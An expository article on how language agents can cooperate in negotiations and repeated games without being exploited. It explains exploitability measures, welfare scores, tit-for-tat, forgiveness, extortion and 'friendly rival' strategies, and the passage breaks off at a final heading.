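# The trade-off between resisting exploitation and cooperating in language agents

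## What do "exploitable" and "cooperative" mean for a language agent?

A language agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and messages over several steps in pursuit of a goal. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes firms that use these agents to haggle with many buyers at once. The other party may well be a language agent too, working for somebody with different interests. An agent that trusts readily will sometimes lose out to a dishonest partner. Its developers can harden it, which means changing its training, prompts or memory to make it harder to exploit, but a hardened agent may retaliate too quickly or reject deals that would have benefited both sides. How bad this trade-off is depends partly on the agents and partly on what people mean by "exploitable" and "cooperative", and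 researchers use each word in several senses.

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent may pay up to $120 for a part, and a supplier's agent may not accept less than $100. Neither agent knows the other's limit. Any price between the limits leaves both companies better off than no deal, and the $20 difference is the surplus the agents have to divide. A price of $110 divides it evenly, while at $101 the supplier's agent has conceded $19 of it. If each agent holds out for most of the surplus until one walks away, neither company gets any of it.

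Real language agents divide such surpluses in ways that are hard to label. In the supply-chain experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language-model buyers took about 71% of the surplus when delay hurt the seller more, and about 40% when delay hurt the buyer more. Theory predicts that fully rational buyers would take near 90% and near 10%. The side less hurt by delay therefore settled for much less than it could have had, and the percentages alone don't show whether this was fairness or softness. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test for language models, nearly all the models captured more surplus as sellers than as buyers, seemingly in part by rejecting offers they would have accepted as buyers. When a deal was possible, GLM 5.1 always reached agreement as a buyer, but only 90.2% of the time as a seller. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 99.8% and 96.5%.

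### Mixed motives and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on what all of them do. The purchase above is a mixed-motive game because the parties share some interests (both want a deal) and conflict on others (the price), so joint gains and exploitation are both possible. In zero-sum games, such as chess and two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses, so the players have nothing to cooperate about.

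A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In the purchase, a sale at any price from $100 to $120 is Pareto efficient, but walking away is not. The purchase also has many Nash equilibria. If the supplier's agent will sell only at $115, the buyer does best to pay $115. Likewise, if the buyer will pay only $105, the supplier's agent does best to accept $105.

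Now shrink the bargaining to a single choice. Each agent either discloses its limit honestly, which counts as cooperating, or misstates it, which counts as defecting. If both are honest they strike a good deal quickly and get 3 points each. If both misstate, the haggling eats up most of the gains and they get 1 each. If only one misstates, it gets 5 and the honest agent gets 0. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied mixed-motive game there is (the agent's own payoff comes first):

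| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when the players meet once. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out in *Multiagent Systems* that it is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient, which makes the game a dilemma.

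A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates may get 0, while one that defects gets at least 1. An agent that cooperates with probability *p* averages only 1 − *p* against a defector, so mixing does not help and the security level is 1. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, equate the security level with the maximin value from game theory. In a two-player game, one can find it by solving the zero-sum game in which the opponent tries only to minimize the player's payoff. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) adds that such an opponent can hold the player to exactly this level, and that no rational player will agree to anything worse. The pair of security levels, here 1 and 1, therefore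 serves as the disagreement point, which is what the two sides fall back on when they fail to agree.

### Scoring the joint outcome

Calling an outcome cooperative requires some score for how well the parties did together. Such a score is a measure of social welfare, and there are several. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the two players' average payoffs and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for what they get if they fail to agree. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give these forms, among others:

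- utilitarian welfare: *u*₁ + *u*₂
- egalitarian welfare: the smaller of *u*₁ − *d*₁ and *u*₂ − *d*₂, with the choice restricted to Pareto-efficient outcomes
- Nash welfare: (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

With the disagreement point at 1 and 1, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma scores 6 on utilitarian welfare, 2 on egalitarian welfare and 4 on the Nash product, while mutual defection scores 2, 0 and 0. When one agent cooperates and the other defects, their payoffs sum to 5, only a little less than the 6 from mutual cooperation, so a researcher who reports only utilitarian welfare could miss that one agent is exploiting the other. The worse-off player's payoff drops from 3 to 0, which is below its disagreement value. The Nash product doesn't apply to this outcome because it makes sense only when both players do at least as well as the disagreement point. In the $20 purchase, utilitarian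 welfare is the same at every price the two sides could agree on, whereas egalitarian and Nash welfare are both highest at $110.

The formulas can also rank outcomes differently. Stastny and colleagues take a game with two equilibria, one giving the players 4 and 1 and the other giving them 2 each. Both players get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Utilitarian welfare is higher in the first equilibrium, by 5 to 4. Egalitarian welfare is higher in the second, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. Nash welfare is highest if the players toss a fair coin to choose between the equilibria, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either equilibrium alone. These calculations don't determine which compromise is right. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change which outcome has the best Nash product, but it can change which has the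 best sum or the best minimum. Using the sum or the minimum therefore assumes that a point for one party is worth as much as a point for the other. That assumption is easy to accept in a matrix game, but much harder when one agent wants dollars and the other wants an early delivery date.

A welfare score also depends on which agents play together. Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself or with partners trained jointly with it, while cross-play pairs it with independently trained agents. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them without coordinating. An agent can do very well in self-play because both sides learned the same convention, and then fail to agree on anything with an independently trained partner. Self-play therefore gives little information about an agent's cooperative robustness, which is how reliably it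 reaches mutually beneficial outcomes with independently built partners, including partners with a different idea of fairness.

### Where exploitability has one meaning

In two-player zero-sum games, nearly everyone means the same thing by "exploitability" because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In any equilibrium of such a game, each player gets exactly its security level, known as the value of the game.

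Shoham and Leyton-Brown argue that in equilibrium the opponent is already playing its best response, which is also the most damaging thing it could do, because its gain is the player's loss. The player's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees at least its current payoff against any opponent. No other strategy could guarantee more, because the player would then gain by switching to it, and the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

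So a player of a zero-sum game has an obvious safe thing to do, and one can measure how far it falls short. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write *J* for what player 1 wins and player 2 loses on average, and define the exploitability of a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ as

½ × [ max *J*(π₁′, π₂) − min *J*(π₁, π₂′) ]

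where the maximum runs over everything player 1 could do and the minimum over everything player 2 could do. In words, this is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent that takes each seat half the time. An agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1, the largest possible, because an opponent who knows its strategy wins every round. An agent that mixes the three moves evenly has an exploitability of 0.

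Rudolph and colleagues give two reasons for aiming at low exploitability. At zero, no opponent can do better than tie on average, and in complicated games, even a low figure above zero tends to go with winning reliably in practice. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for games as different as chess and poker, adds that equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable. If each player takes its strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium, so the players don't have to coordinate. *Student of Games* also acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee is "less meaningful" outside this setting, and the $20 purchase shows why. "Sell only at $115" belongs to one equilibrium and "buy only at $105" belongs to another, so a seller and a buyer who use these strategies together never reach a deal.

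Exploitability also has two valid formulas. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) computes how much each player could gain by switching to its best response, and averages this over the players. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) computes how far each player's payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays a best response, and averages that. The two results are identical in a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is the other's loss, but they can differ in other games. For example, if two agents always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each could gain 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting, so their exploitability is 2 by the first definition. If the other defected, each would fall 1 − 0 = 1 below its security level, which stands in here for the value of the game, so their exploitability is 1 by the second.

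Exploitability is also hard to calculate in practice. *Approximate exploitability* notes that an exact calculation requires a pass through the entire tree of possible plays, and that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The tree for a negotiation in free-form English is hardly smaller, so testers of language agents have to rely on the most effective exploiters they can build. If those exploiters fail, the agent may be robust, or there may be a better exploiter that nobody has invented yet.

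### Four things it can mean elsewhere

In mixed-motive games the word covers at least four quantities. Each answers a reasonable question, and they are not the same question.

Worst-case loss is how far an agent's payoff can fall below its security level against the most damaging opponent. It generalizes the zero-sum notion. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, a strategy is safe if it guarantees the value of the game, and ε-safe if it guarantees at least that value minus ε. An agent's worst-case loss is the smallest ε for which its strategy would be ε-safe if the security level replaced the value of the game. A weakness of this measure is that most partners are not trying to do damage. In an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, a player chooses between two rows. The top row gives 100 if the other player goes left and just under 1 if the other goes right, while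 the bottom row gives 2 or 1. An agent that cares only about its worst case picks the bottom row, which avoids losing a tiny fraction of a point if the other player goes right but gives up 98 points if the other goes left. For such games, *Safe Equilibrium* proposes a compromise in which each player allows for an opponent that does its worst with some small probability and otherwise pursues its own interest.

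Deviation gain is how much a self-interested partner gains by switching from cooperation to its best response against the agent, so it measures the partner's temptation to cheat. If an agent has a high deviation gain, an ordinary profit-seeking company would learn to cheat it, even without malice. Measuring the gain requires a baseline for what the partner would have earned otherwise, and a common choice is what the agents earn in self-play. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) uses that baseline to score language models in a board game of armament and disarmament.

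*Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) uses "exploitability" in another sense, to mean distance from equilibrium. It is the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The sum is zero exactly when the players are in equilibrium. This measure is useful for computing equilibria, but it applies to a whole set of strategies, so a single agent has no distance from equilibrium until we specify its partners. It also does not distinguish between equilibria, so a pair stuck in mutual defection scores zero.

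Lastly, exploitation can mean earning less than the opponent. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) uses this sense, which is close to what people mean when they say somebody came off worse in a deal. It gives strange results in bargaining, though. At a price of $101, the supplier gains $1 and the manufacturer $19, so the supplier earns $18 less and counts as exploited, even though it is better off than if its agent had walked away. An agent trained never to earn less than its opponent would refuse this deal. It would have acquired what Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, lists as a positional preference, a preference for ending up better off than others.

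### Three strategies over ten rounds

Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and both know the number of rounds in advance. One strategy is to always cooperate, and another is to always defect. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport entered in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It is the simplest case of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not.

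Against a copy of itself, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 points per round, an agent that always defects gets 1, and tit-for-tat gets 3. An opponent that always defects does the most damage to all three. Against it, the cooperator gets 0 per round and the defector gets 1. Tit-for-tat averages 0.9 over ten rounds, because it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, when both agents defect. No opponent can push that average lower. To exploit tit-for-tat a second time, an opponent would first have to cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which gives tit-for-tat 5 points.

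A greedy opponent behaves differently from a malicious one. Against tit-for-tat, its best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, or 3.2 per round, 0.2 more than it would get by playing tit-for-tat itself. Defecting from the start would earn only 14 points in total. Against the unconditional cooperator, the greedy opponent defects every time and gets 5 per round instead of 3. Against the unconditional defector, it gets 1 per round whether it plays its best response or copies the agent's strategy.

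How far can tit-for-tat fall behind? Its opponent can get ahead by 5 points with a single defection but has to give back those 5 points before it can repeat the trick. Duersch and colleagues proved that this holds in every symmetric game with two players and two actions: over any number of rounds, tit-for-tat never trails by more than the largest payoff difference a single round allows. Here that is 5 points in total, or 0.5 per round over ten rounds. (With more actions the protection can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always plays the move that beats her own previous move will beat tit-for-tat in every round after the first.)

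In points per round, the three strategies come out as follows:

| Strategy | Self-play payoff | Lowest possible payoff | Worst-case loss | Deviation gain | Distance from equilibrium in self-play | Largest deficit to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Always defecting gets a perfect score on all four exploitability measures, but it is the worst strategy in the table for welfare. Two agents that always defect earn a combined 2 points a round, while two cooperators or two tit-for-tat players earn 6. A developer who minimised any of the exploitability measures alone could therefore end up with an agent that never cooperates. Self-play results alone, however, would give a developer no reason to prefer tit-for-tat to an agent that any partner can exploit.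 The choice of measure thus settles much of the dispute about whether an agent is too soft or too hard before any experiment is run. Which measure is best depends partly on what sort of partners the agent will meet.

The zero for deviation gain in the second row depends on the baseline. If the partner starts out cooperating with the defector and earning 0, switching to its best response earns it 1, a gain of 1. But the partner is only protecting itself by switching, not exploiting the defector. Two papers can report different deviation gains for the same agent because they use different baselines.

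### Disposition and skill

The table does not distinguish what an agent is inclined to do from what it is able to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* makes this distinction, calling the first propensities, or dispositions, and the second capabilities. An agent can be very willing to cooperate but very bad at it. Always cooperating takes no skill, but tit-for-tat takes a little because the agent has to recognise a defection. This can be difficult in a real negotiation, where a buyer may not be able to tell that a supplier has misstated its costs. Mukobi and colleagues define cooperative capabilities as skills that help agents achieve the goals they share with others, and they include the ability to punish defectors.

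More cooperativeness is not always better. The foundation distinguishes it from pure altruism and remarks that an agent that always cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas would probably have little use in the real world. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) likewise scores cooperativeness from −3 (refusing to collaborate, whatever the task calls for) to +3 (insisting on collaborating, whatever the task calls for), and an agent at either extreme will get some tasks wrong. This scale covers only the drive to work together on mutual goals, and a separate scale covers one-sided charity.

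Confusing disposition with skill leads to bad inferences from experiments. Tilli warns that present language agents are not very strategic, and that a scenario's wording affects their choices in ways unrelated to its payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is also surely in their training data. A model that cooperates in a test may do so because it values the joint outcome, because it recognises the puzzle, or because it has not noticed that it could gain by defecting. In the last case, the cooperation may disappear as the model gets cleverer, which would make the test result falsely reassuring.

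A skilled agent is not necessarily a well-intentioned one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* cautions that many of these capabilities are dual-use. An agent that is good at estimating the other side's limit can use the estimate to find a price that suits both, or to extract as much money as possible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) argues that gains in coercive skill on all sides should largely cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up, so research that improves both should do good on balance. This argument looks sound if all agents improve at about the same pace. If one company's agent is far ahead of the agents it deals with, their coercive skill would offset little of its own.

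### Trust and forgiveness

Trust and forgiveness are both part of a cooperative disposition and are easy to confuse. Trust is what an agent assumes about a partner before it has any evidence, while forgiveness is how it responds after a partner has let it down. Tilli's list of agent properties has separate entries for these baseline assumptions and for the related skill of judging who is trustworthy. Forgiveness has as its opposites vengefulness and, in some settings, punitiveness, which the foundation says can promote either cooperation or conflict depending on the context.

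Cooperativeness and exploitability can vary separately in the ten-round game. Consider a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round and copies its partner from then on. No partner can push it below its security level of 1 per round. But two such agents copy each other's opening defection in every later round and earn 1 per round instead of 3, two thirds less, because of a single changed move. The change also makes the deviation gain misleading. A partner that cooperates with the suspicious agent until the last round, and only then defects, earns 2.9 per round. That is 1.9 more than the self-play figure, which gives the suspicious agent nearly as bad a score as the unconditional cooperator. Yet the suspicious agent also earns 2.9, so the formula records exploitation even though the partner's behavior left both agents better off than in self-play.

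The grim trigger strategy starts out trusting but never forgives. It cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Its self-play payoff is 3, its lowest possible payoff 0.9, its deviation gain 0.2 and its largest deficit 0.5, all the same as tit-for-tat's. The two strategies differ only when a player makes a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident in the first round, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 per round over the ten rounds. After the same accident, two grim trigger players average 1.3. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, is meant to do better than either. Language agents misread messages and make mistakes, so a test without such errors cannot distinguish a forgiving agent from an unforgiving one.

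## Can an agent in a repeated game cooperate without being exploited?

An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma only once cannot cooperate without risking exploitation, because only defection guarantees its security level, and defection rules out the 3 points from mutual cooperation. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) points out that playing a fixed number of rounds does not help perfectly rational players. In a ten-round game, both players defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to influence. Both can foresee this, so they also defect in the ninth round, where cooperating would not change what happens in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

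This unravelling depends on a known last round. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that the agent plays tit-for-tat. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 instead of 3 in the round of its defection, a gain of 2. If there is a next round, tit-for-tat retaliates and the partner gets 0 instead of 3. The defection therefore loses points on average whenever 3δ is more than 2, or δ is more than 2/3. A partner that defects for good gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it loses points on average whenever δ is more than 1/2. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals*, derive both conditions for general payoffs. At δ = 2/3 the game lasts only three rounds on average, so reciprocity can work in fairly short games as long as neither player knows when they will end.

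### The folk theorem

The general result is the folk theorem. It covers any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the four outcomes could produce and that gives each player more than its security level. If another round is likely enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those payoffs. In the proof, the players follow an agreed sequence of moves under the threat that if either departs from it, both will defect for the rest of the game. A player that departs gains a few points once and then earns 1 per round, which is less than it would have earned by keeping to the agreement.

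A threat only deters if the other player expects the agent to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a threat to defect is easy to make credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium. Once each player expects the other to defect, neither can do better by cooperating, so the punisher has no reason to relent.

The threat of punishment lets an agent trust its partner at little risk. If the agent opens by cooperating and then punishes defection, its worst-case loss averages 0.1 points per round over ten rounds and 0.01 over 100. In return, it has a chance at 2 extra points in every round.

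The folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, though. Mutual defection forever is an equilibrium, and so is an arrangement in which one player defects every second round while the other always cooperates. This gives them 4 and 1.5 on average, but the second player would get only 1 if it refused this arrangement. An agent can thus be safe, in the sense of getting at least its security level, and still get only half of what an even-handed arrangement would have given it.

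### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

So far the players have always made the moves they intended, but suppose each occasionally makes the opposite move by accident. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, analyse such games by working out the share of time the players spend in each situation, which is a short calculation when both play tit-for-tat.

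They begin by cooperating. An accidental defection starts the alternating feud described earlier, in which they average 2.5 points each. The feud lasts until the next mistake. If that mistake is an accidental cooperation, both players go back to cooperating. If it is an accidental defection, both players defect from then on, until yet another mistake restarts the feud. Each of these phases lasts until somebody slips, so they are equally long on average, and every second phase is a feud. The players therefore spend half their time feuding, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection:

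½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

This sum does not depend on how often mistakes happen. A pair that makes a mistake once in a thousand rounds reaches the same long-run average as a pair that makes one every ten rounds, but takes longer to get there. For two grim trigger players, the long-run average falls towards 1.

### How much can an agent forgive?

The obvious remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat, which *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) credits to a 1985 paper by Molander, always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after the partner defects. If *q* is too large, partners can exploit the strategy by defecting.

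Consider a partner that defects once and then cooperates, in a game with no foreseeable end. It gains 2 points in the round of the defection. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and retaliation costs the partner 3 points. After that the agent sees a cooperative move and cooperates again. The partner's net gain is

2 − 3(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1

which is positive when *q* is more than 1/3.

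Now consider a partner that always defects. In each round the agent cooperates with probability *q*, which gives the partner 5 points, and otherwise defects, which gives it 1. The partner averages

5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*

which is more than the 3 points from honest cooperation when *q* is more than 1/2.

Only the lower limit matters. At *q* = 0.4, for example, a constant defector earns only 2.6 per round, but a partner that defects every other round earns 3.1, while the agent earns 2.1. A tester who tried only constant defectors would conclude that the agent was safe. The review *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) gives the general formula for the limit, which is the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). Here *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are the payoffs for defecting on a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection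 and cooperating with a defector, in this case 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Forgiveness lets a constant defector exploit the agent even when *q* is below the limit. The agent gets 0 whenever it forgives and 1 whenever it retaliates, so it averages 1 − *q* per round. At *q* = 1/3 that is about 0.67 instead of 1. Tit-for-tat's loss per round shrinks as the game gets longer, but the generous agent's stays at a third of a point.

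The table shows both sides of the trade-off. The second column assumes that the two players together make one mistake per hundred rounds, and the other columns assume no mistakes. All figures are long-run averages per round except those in the last column, which are one-off gains.

| Share of defections forgiven | Agent's payoff with a copy of itself | Agent's payoff against a constant defector | Constant defector's payoff | Partner's gain from one defection |
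|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 1/3 | 2.99 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2.99 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 2.99 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

An agent that forgives one defection in ten gets nearly all the benefit of forgiveness. It recovers 0.7 of the 0.75 points that tit-for-tat loses to mistakes, and gives up only 0.1 points against a constant defector. If some of an agent's partners are copies of itself and the rest always defect, an agent that forgives a tenth of defections outscores tit-for-tat as long as defectors make up less than about 88% of its partners. For an agent that forgives a third, the threshold is about 69%. So a developer should usually want some forgiveness, but less than the incentive limit allows.

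How much an agent can forgive depends on how common mistakes are and how long the game is likely to last. If mistakes are ten times as common, forgiving a tenth of defections yields only 2.67 with a copy, while forgiving a third yields 2.86. A noisy channel therefore calls for more forgiveness, but it also increases what the agent loses by forgiving. Shorter games call for less forgiveness. With a chance δ of another round, a single defection lowers the defector's payoff only if *q* is below 1 − 2/(3δ). This limit is about 0.33 when δ is close to 1, and falls to 0.26 when δ is 0.9 and the game lasts ten rounds on average. At δ = 2/3 it reaches zero, and any forgiveness gives the other player a reason to defect.

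Other simple forgiving strategies also have weaknesses. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. It would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it, but a partner that knows the rule can defect every second round without punishment, earning 4 per round to the agent's 1.5. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5, and otherwise switches. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But against a constant defector, the strategy cooperates every other round and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 3, as much as it would earn by cooperating.

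### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a subtler way to exploit a partner. A player using what they called a zero-determinant strategy can impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. The name refers to a determinant in the payoff formula that these strategies set to zero. An extortionate strategy makes its user's surplus, meaning earnings above the 1 point from mutual defection, a fixed multiple of the partner's surplus.

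Here is an example that doubles the partner's surplus. The extortioner defects in the first round and then chooses its probability of cooperating by looking at the previous round:

- 8/9 if both cooperated
- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated
- 1/3 if only the partner cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of rounds in which both cooperate, only the extortioner cooperates, and only the partner cooperates. Over a long game, the extortioner switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. It switches to defection after 1/9 of the rounds counted in *a* and 1/2 of those counted in *b*, and it switches back after 1/3 of those counted in *c*, so *a*/9 + *b*/2 = *c*/3, or 2*a* + 9*b* = 6*c*.

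The extortioner's average surplus is 2*a* − *b* + 4*c*, and the partner's is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Subtracting twice the partner's surplus from the extortioner's leaves −2*a* − 9*b* + 6*c*, which is zero by the previous equation. The partner's choices affect *a*, *b* and *c*, but the extortioner's average surplus is always twice the partner's.

A partner that always cooperates earns 2.25 per round against this strategy, and the extortioner earns 3.5. If the partner always defects, both get 1. So a partner that cares only about its own payoff does best to always cooperate, and one that learns by trial and error tends to drift that way, since whatever raises its own payoff raises the extortioner's by twice as much. Tit-for-tat never gives in. It equalises the two players' long-run payoffs, and since the extortioner's surplus above 1 must be twice its partner's, the payoffs can be equal only if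 both are 1. Tit-for-tat therefore gets 1.25 points per round less than it would get by submitting. Two extortioners that meet also get 1 each.

People often refuse as well. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski matched human players with extortionate and generous computer programs without telling them about their opponents. The extortionate program outscored every human it played, but the generous program earned more on average because people cooperated more with it. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have earned them. People who haggle with a company's language agent will usually know it is a program, so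 the second experiment may be the better guide to how they would respond, although neither experiment involved free conversation.

### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

Hilbe and colleagues sorted strategies by what they guarantee. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and if the other player's actions push the partner's payoff below 3 per round, the other player also earns less than 3. Nobody can profit by cheating it, so its deviation gain is zero. A rival strategy, which they call competitive, never earns less than its opponent. It has no worst-case loss in this prisoner's dilemma, because the two players' payoffs always add up to at least 2 per round, and a player that earns at least as much as its opponent therefore gets at least 1. Constant defection and extortion are rival strategies, while generous tit-for-tat is a partner strategy as long as *q* stays under the limit.

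No strategy can be both a partner and a rival if the game has a finite expected length. A partner must never defect first, while a rival must never cooperate first, because a player who always defects would gain from that first cooperation and the rival might never catch up. If the game goes on forever and future points count as much as present ones, a single round no longer matters, and tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival as long as nobody makes mistakes. With mistakes, tit-for-tat still never scores less than its opponent in the long run, but two copies playing each other average only 2.25 points per round.

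An agent has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones, but the two look the same when they happen. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for strategies that manage both. These "friendly rivals" restore full cooperation with a copy of themselves when mistakes are rare, and never earn less than their opponent in the long run. The search covered only deterministic strategies. None of the 16 that remember one round qualifies, and only 8 of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do. About 7 trillion of those that remember three rounds qualify, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

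Yi and colleagues had already found such a strategy, with two rounds of memory. It normally plays tit-for-tat, but after defecting by accident, it does the opposite of whatever its partner last did. It returns to tit-for-tat when both players cooperate again, or when the partner defects twice in a row while the strategy cooperates.

Murase and Baek prefer a three-round strategy that they call CAPRI, after its rules:

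1. Cooperate while both are cooperating.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
3. Punish a partner's defection by defecting once.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

Suppose one of two CAPRI players defects by accident. In the next round, the other player defects while the first cooperates and gets 0. Both then return to cooperating, having averaged 2.5 points each over the two rounds. A player that defects deliberately and then accepts the same punishment gets 5 and then 0, one point less than it would have got from cooperating twice. If it refuses the punishment by defecting again, the last rule applies and CAPRI defects against it. CAPRI can therefore respond to what its partner does next without having to infer why the partner defected.

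In the long run, and when mistakes are rare, such a strategy scores perfectly on worst-case loss, deviation gain and deficit to the opponent, and it earns 3 with a copy of itself. Its user can publish it, because knowing the rules in advance does not help an opponent outscore it. It also doesn't need to be tuned to the exact payoffs, as long as mutual cooperation is the best joint outcome and exploiting is better than being exploited. On their own, these results would imply that the trade-off arises only because of short memories.

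But the result rests on demanding assumptions: the game never ends, future points count as much as present ones, mistakes are very rare, and both players see the same accurate record of past moves. If a buyer wrongly concludes that a supplier has lied about its costs, the supplier will not know that it is expected to accept punishment, and its failure to do so will look like further bad faith.

Friendly rivals are also guaranteed to cooperate fully only with copies of themselves. CAPRI's rules imply that a single mistake can lead it and ordinary tit-for-tat into prolonged mutual defection, even though both strategies are cooperative and hard to exploit. If CAPRI defects by mistake, it accepts its punishment and the pair recovers. If tit-for-tat defects by mistake, it cooperates while CAPRI punishes it, as CAPRI requires, but then copies the punishment. CAPRI treats this as a new offence,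 and within a few rounds both defect. They keep defecting until CAPRI cooperates by mistake, since the same mistake by tit-for-tat doesn't restore cooperation. If both players make mistakes equally often, they spend half their time in mutual defection and receive an average payoff of 2 per round, less than two tit-for-tat players would.

Cooperating without being exploited is harder in games with more players or more actions. In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a friendly rival for groups of *n* players, but it requires memory of the last 2*n* − 1 rounds, which is 19 rounds for a group of ten. According to Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, tit-for-tat is guaranteed not to fall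 behind in a symmetric two-player game only if the game is a potential game, meaning that a single function tracks what each player would gain by changing its action. Copying a more successful opponent gives the same guarantee only if no set of actions beats one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. A negotiation over price, quality and delivery date is not symmetric, so it is often unclear what "earning less than the opponent" would mean.

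Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* and found none that did well across the whole range of conditions. DBS, a strategy that does well under noise, builds a simple model of how its partner responds and ignores occasional departures from that model. In *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, it came first in the noisy tournament but twelfth in the one without noise.

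### Reciprocity without labelled moves

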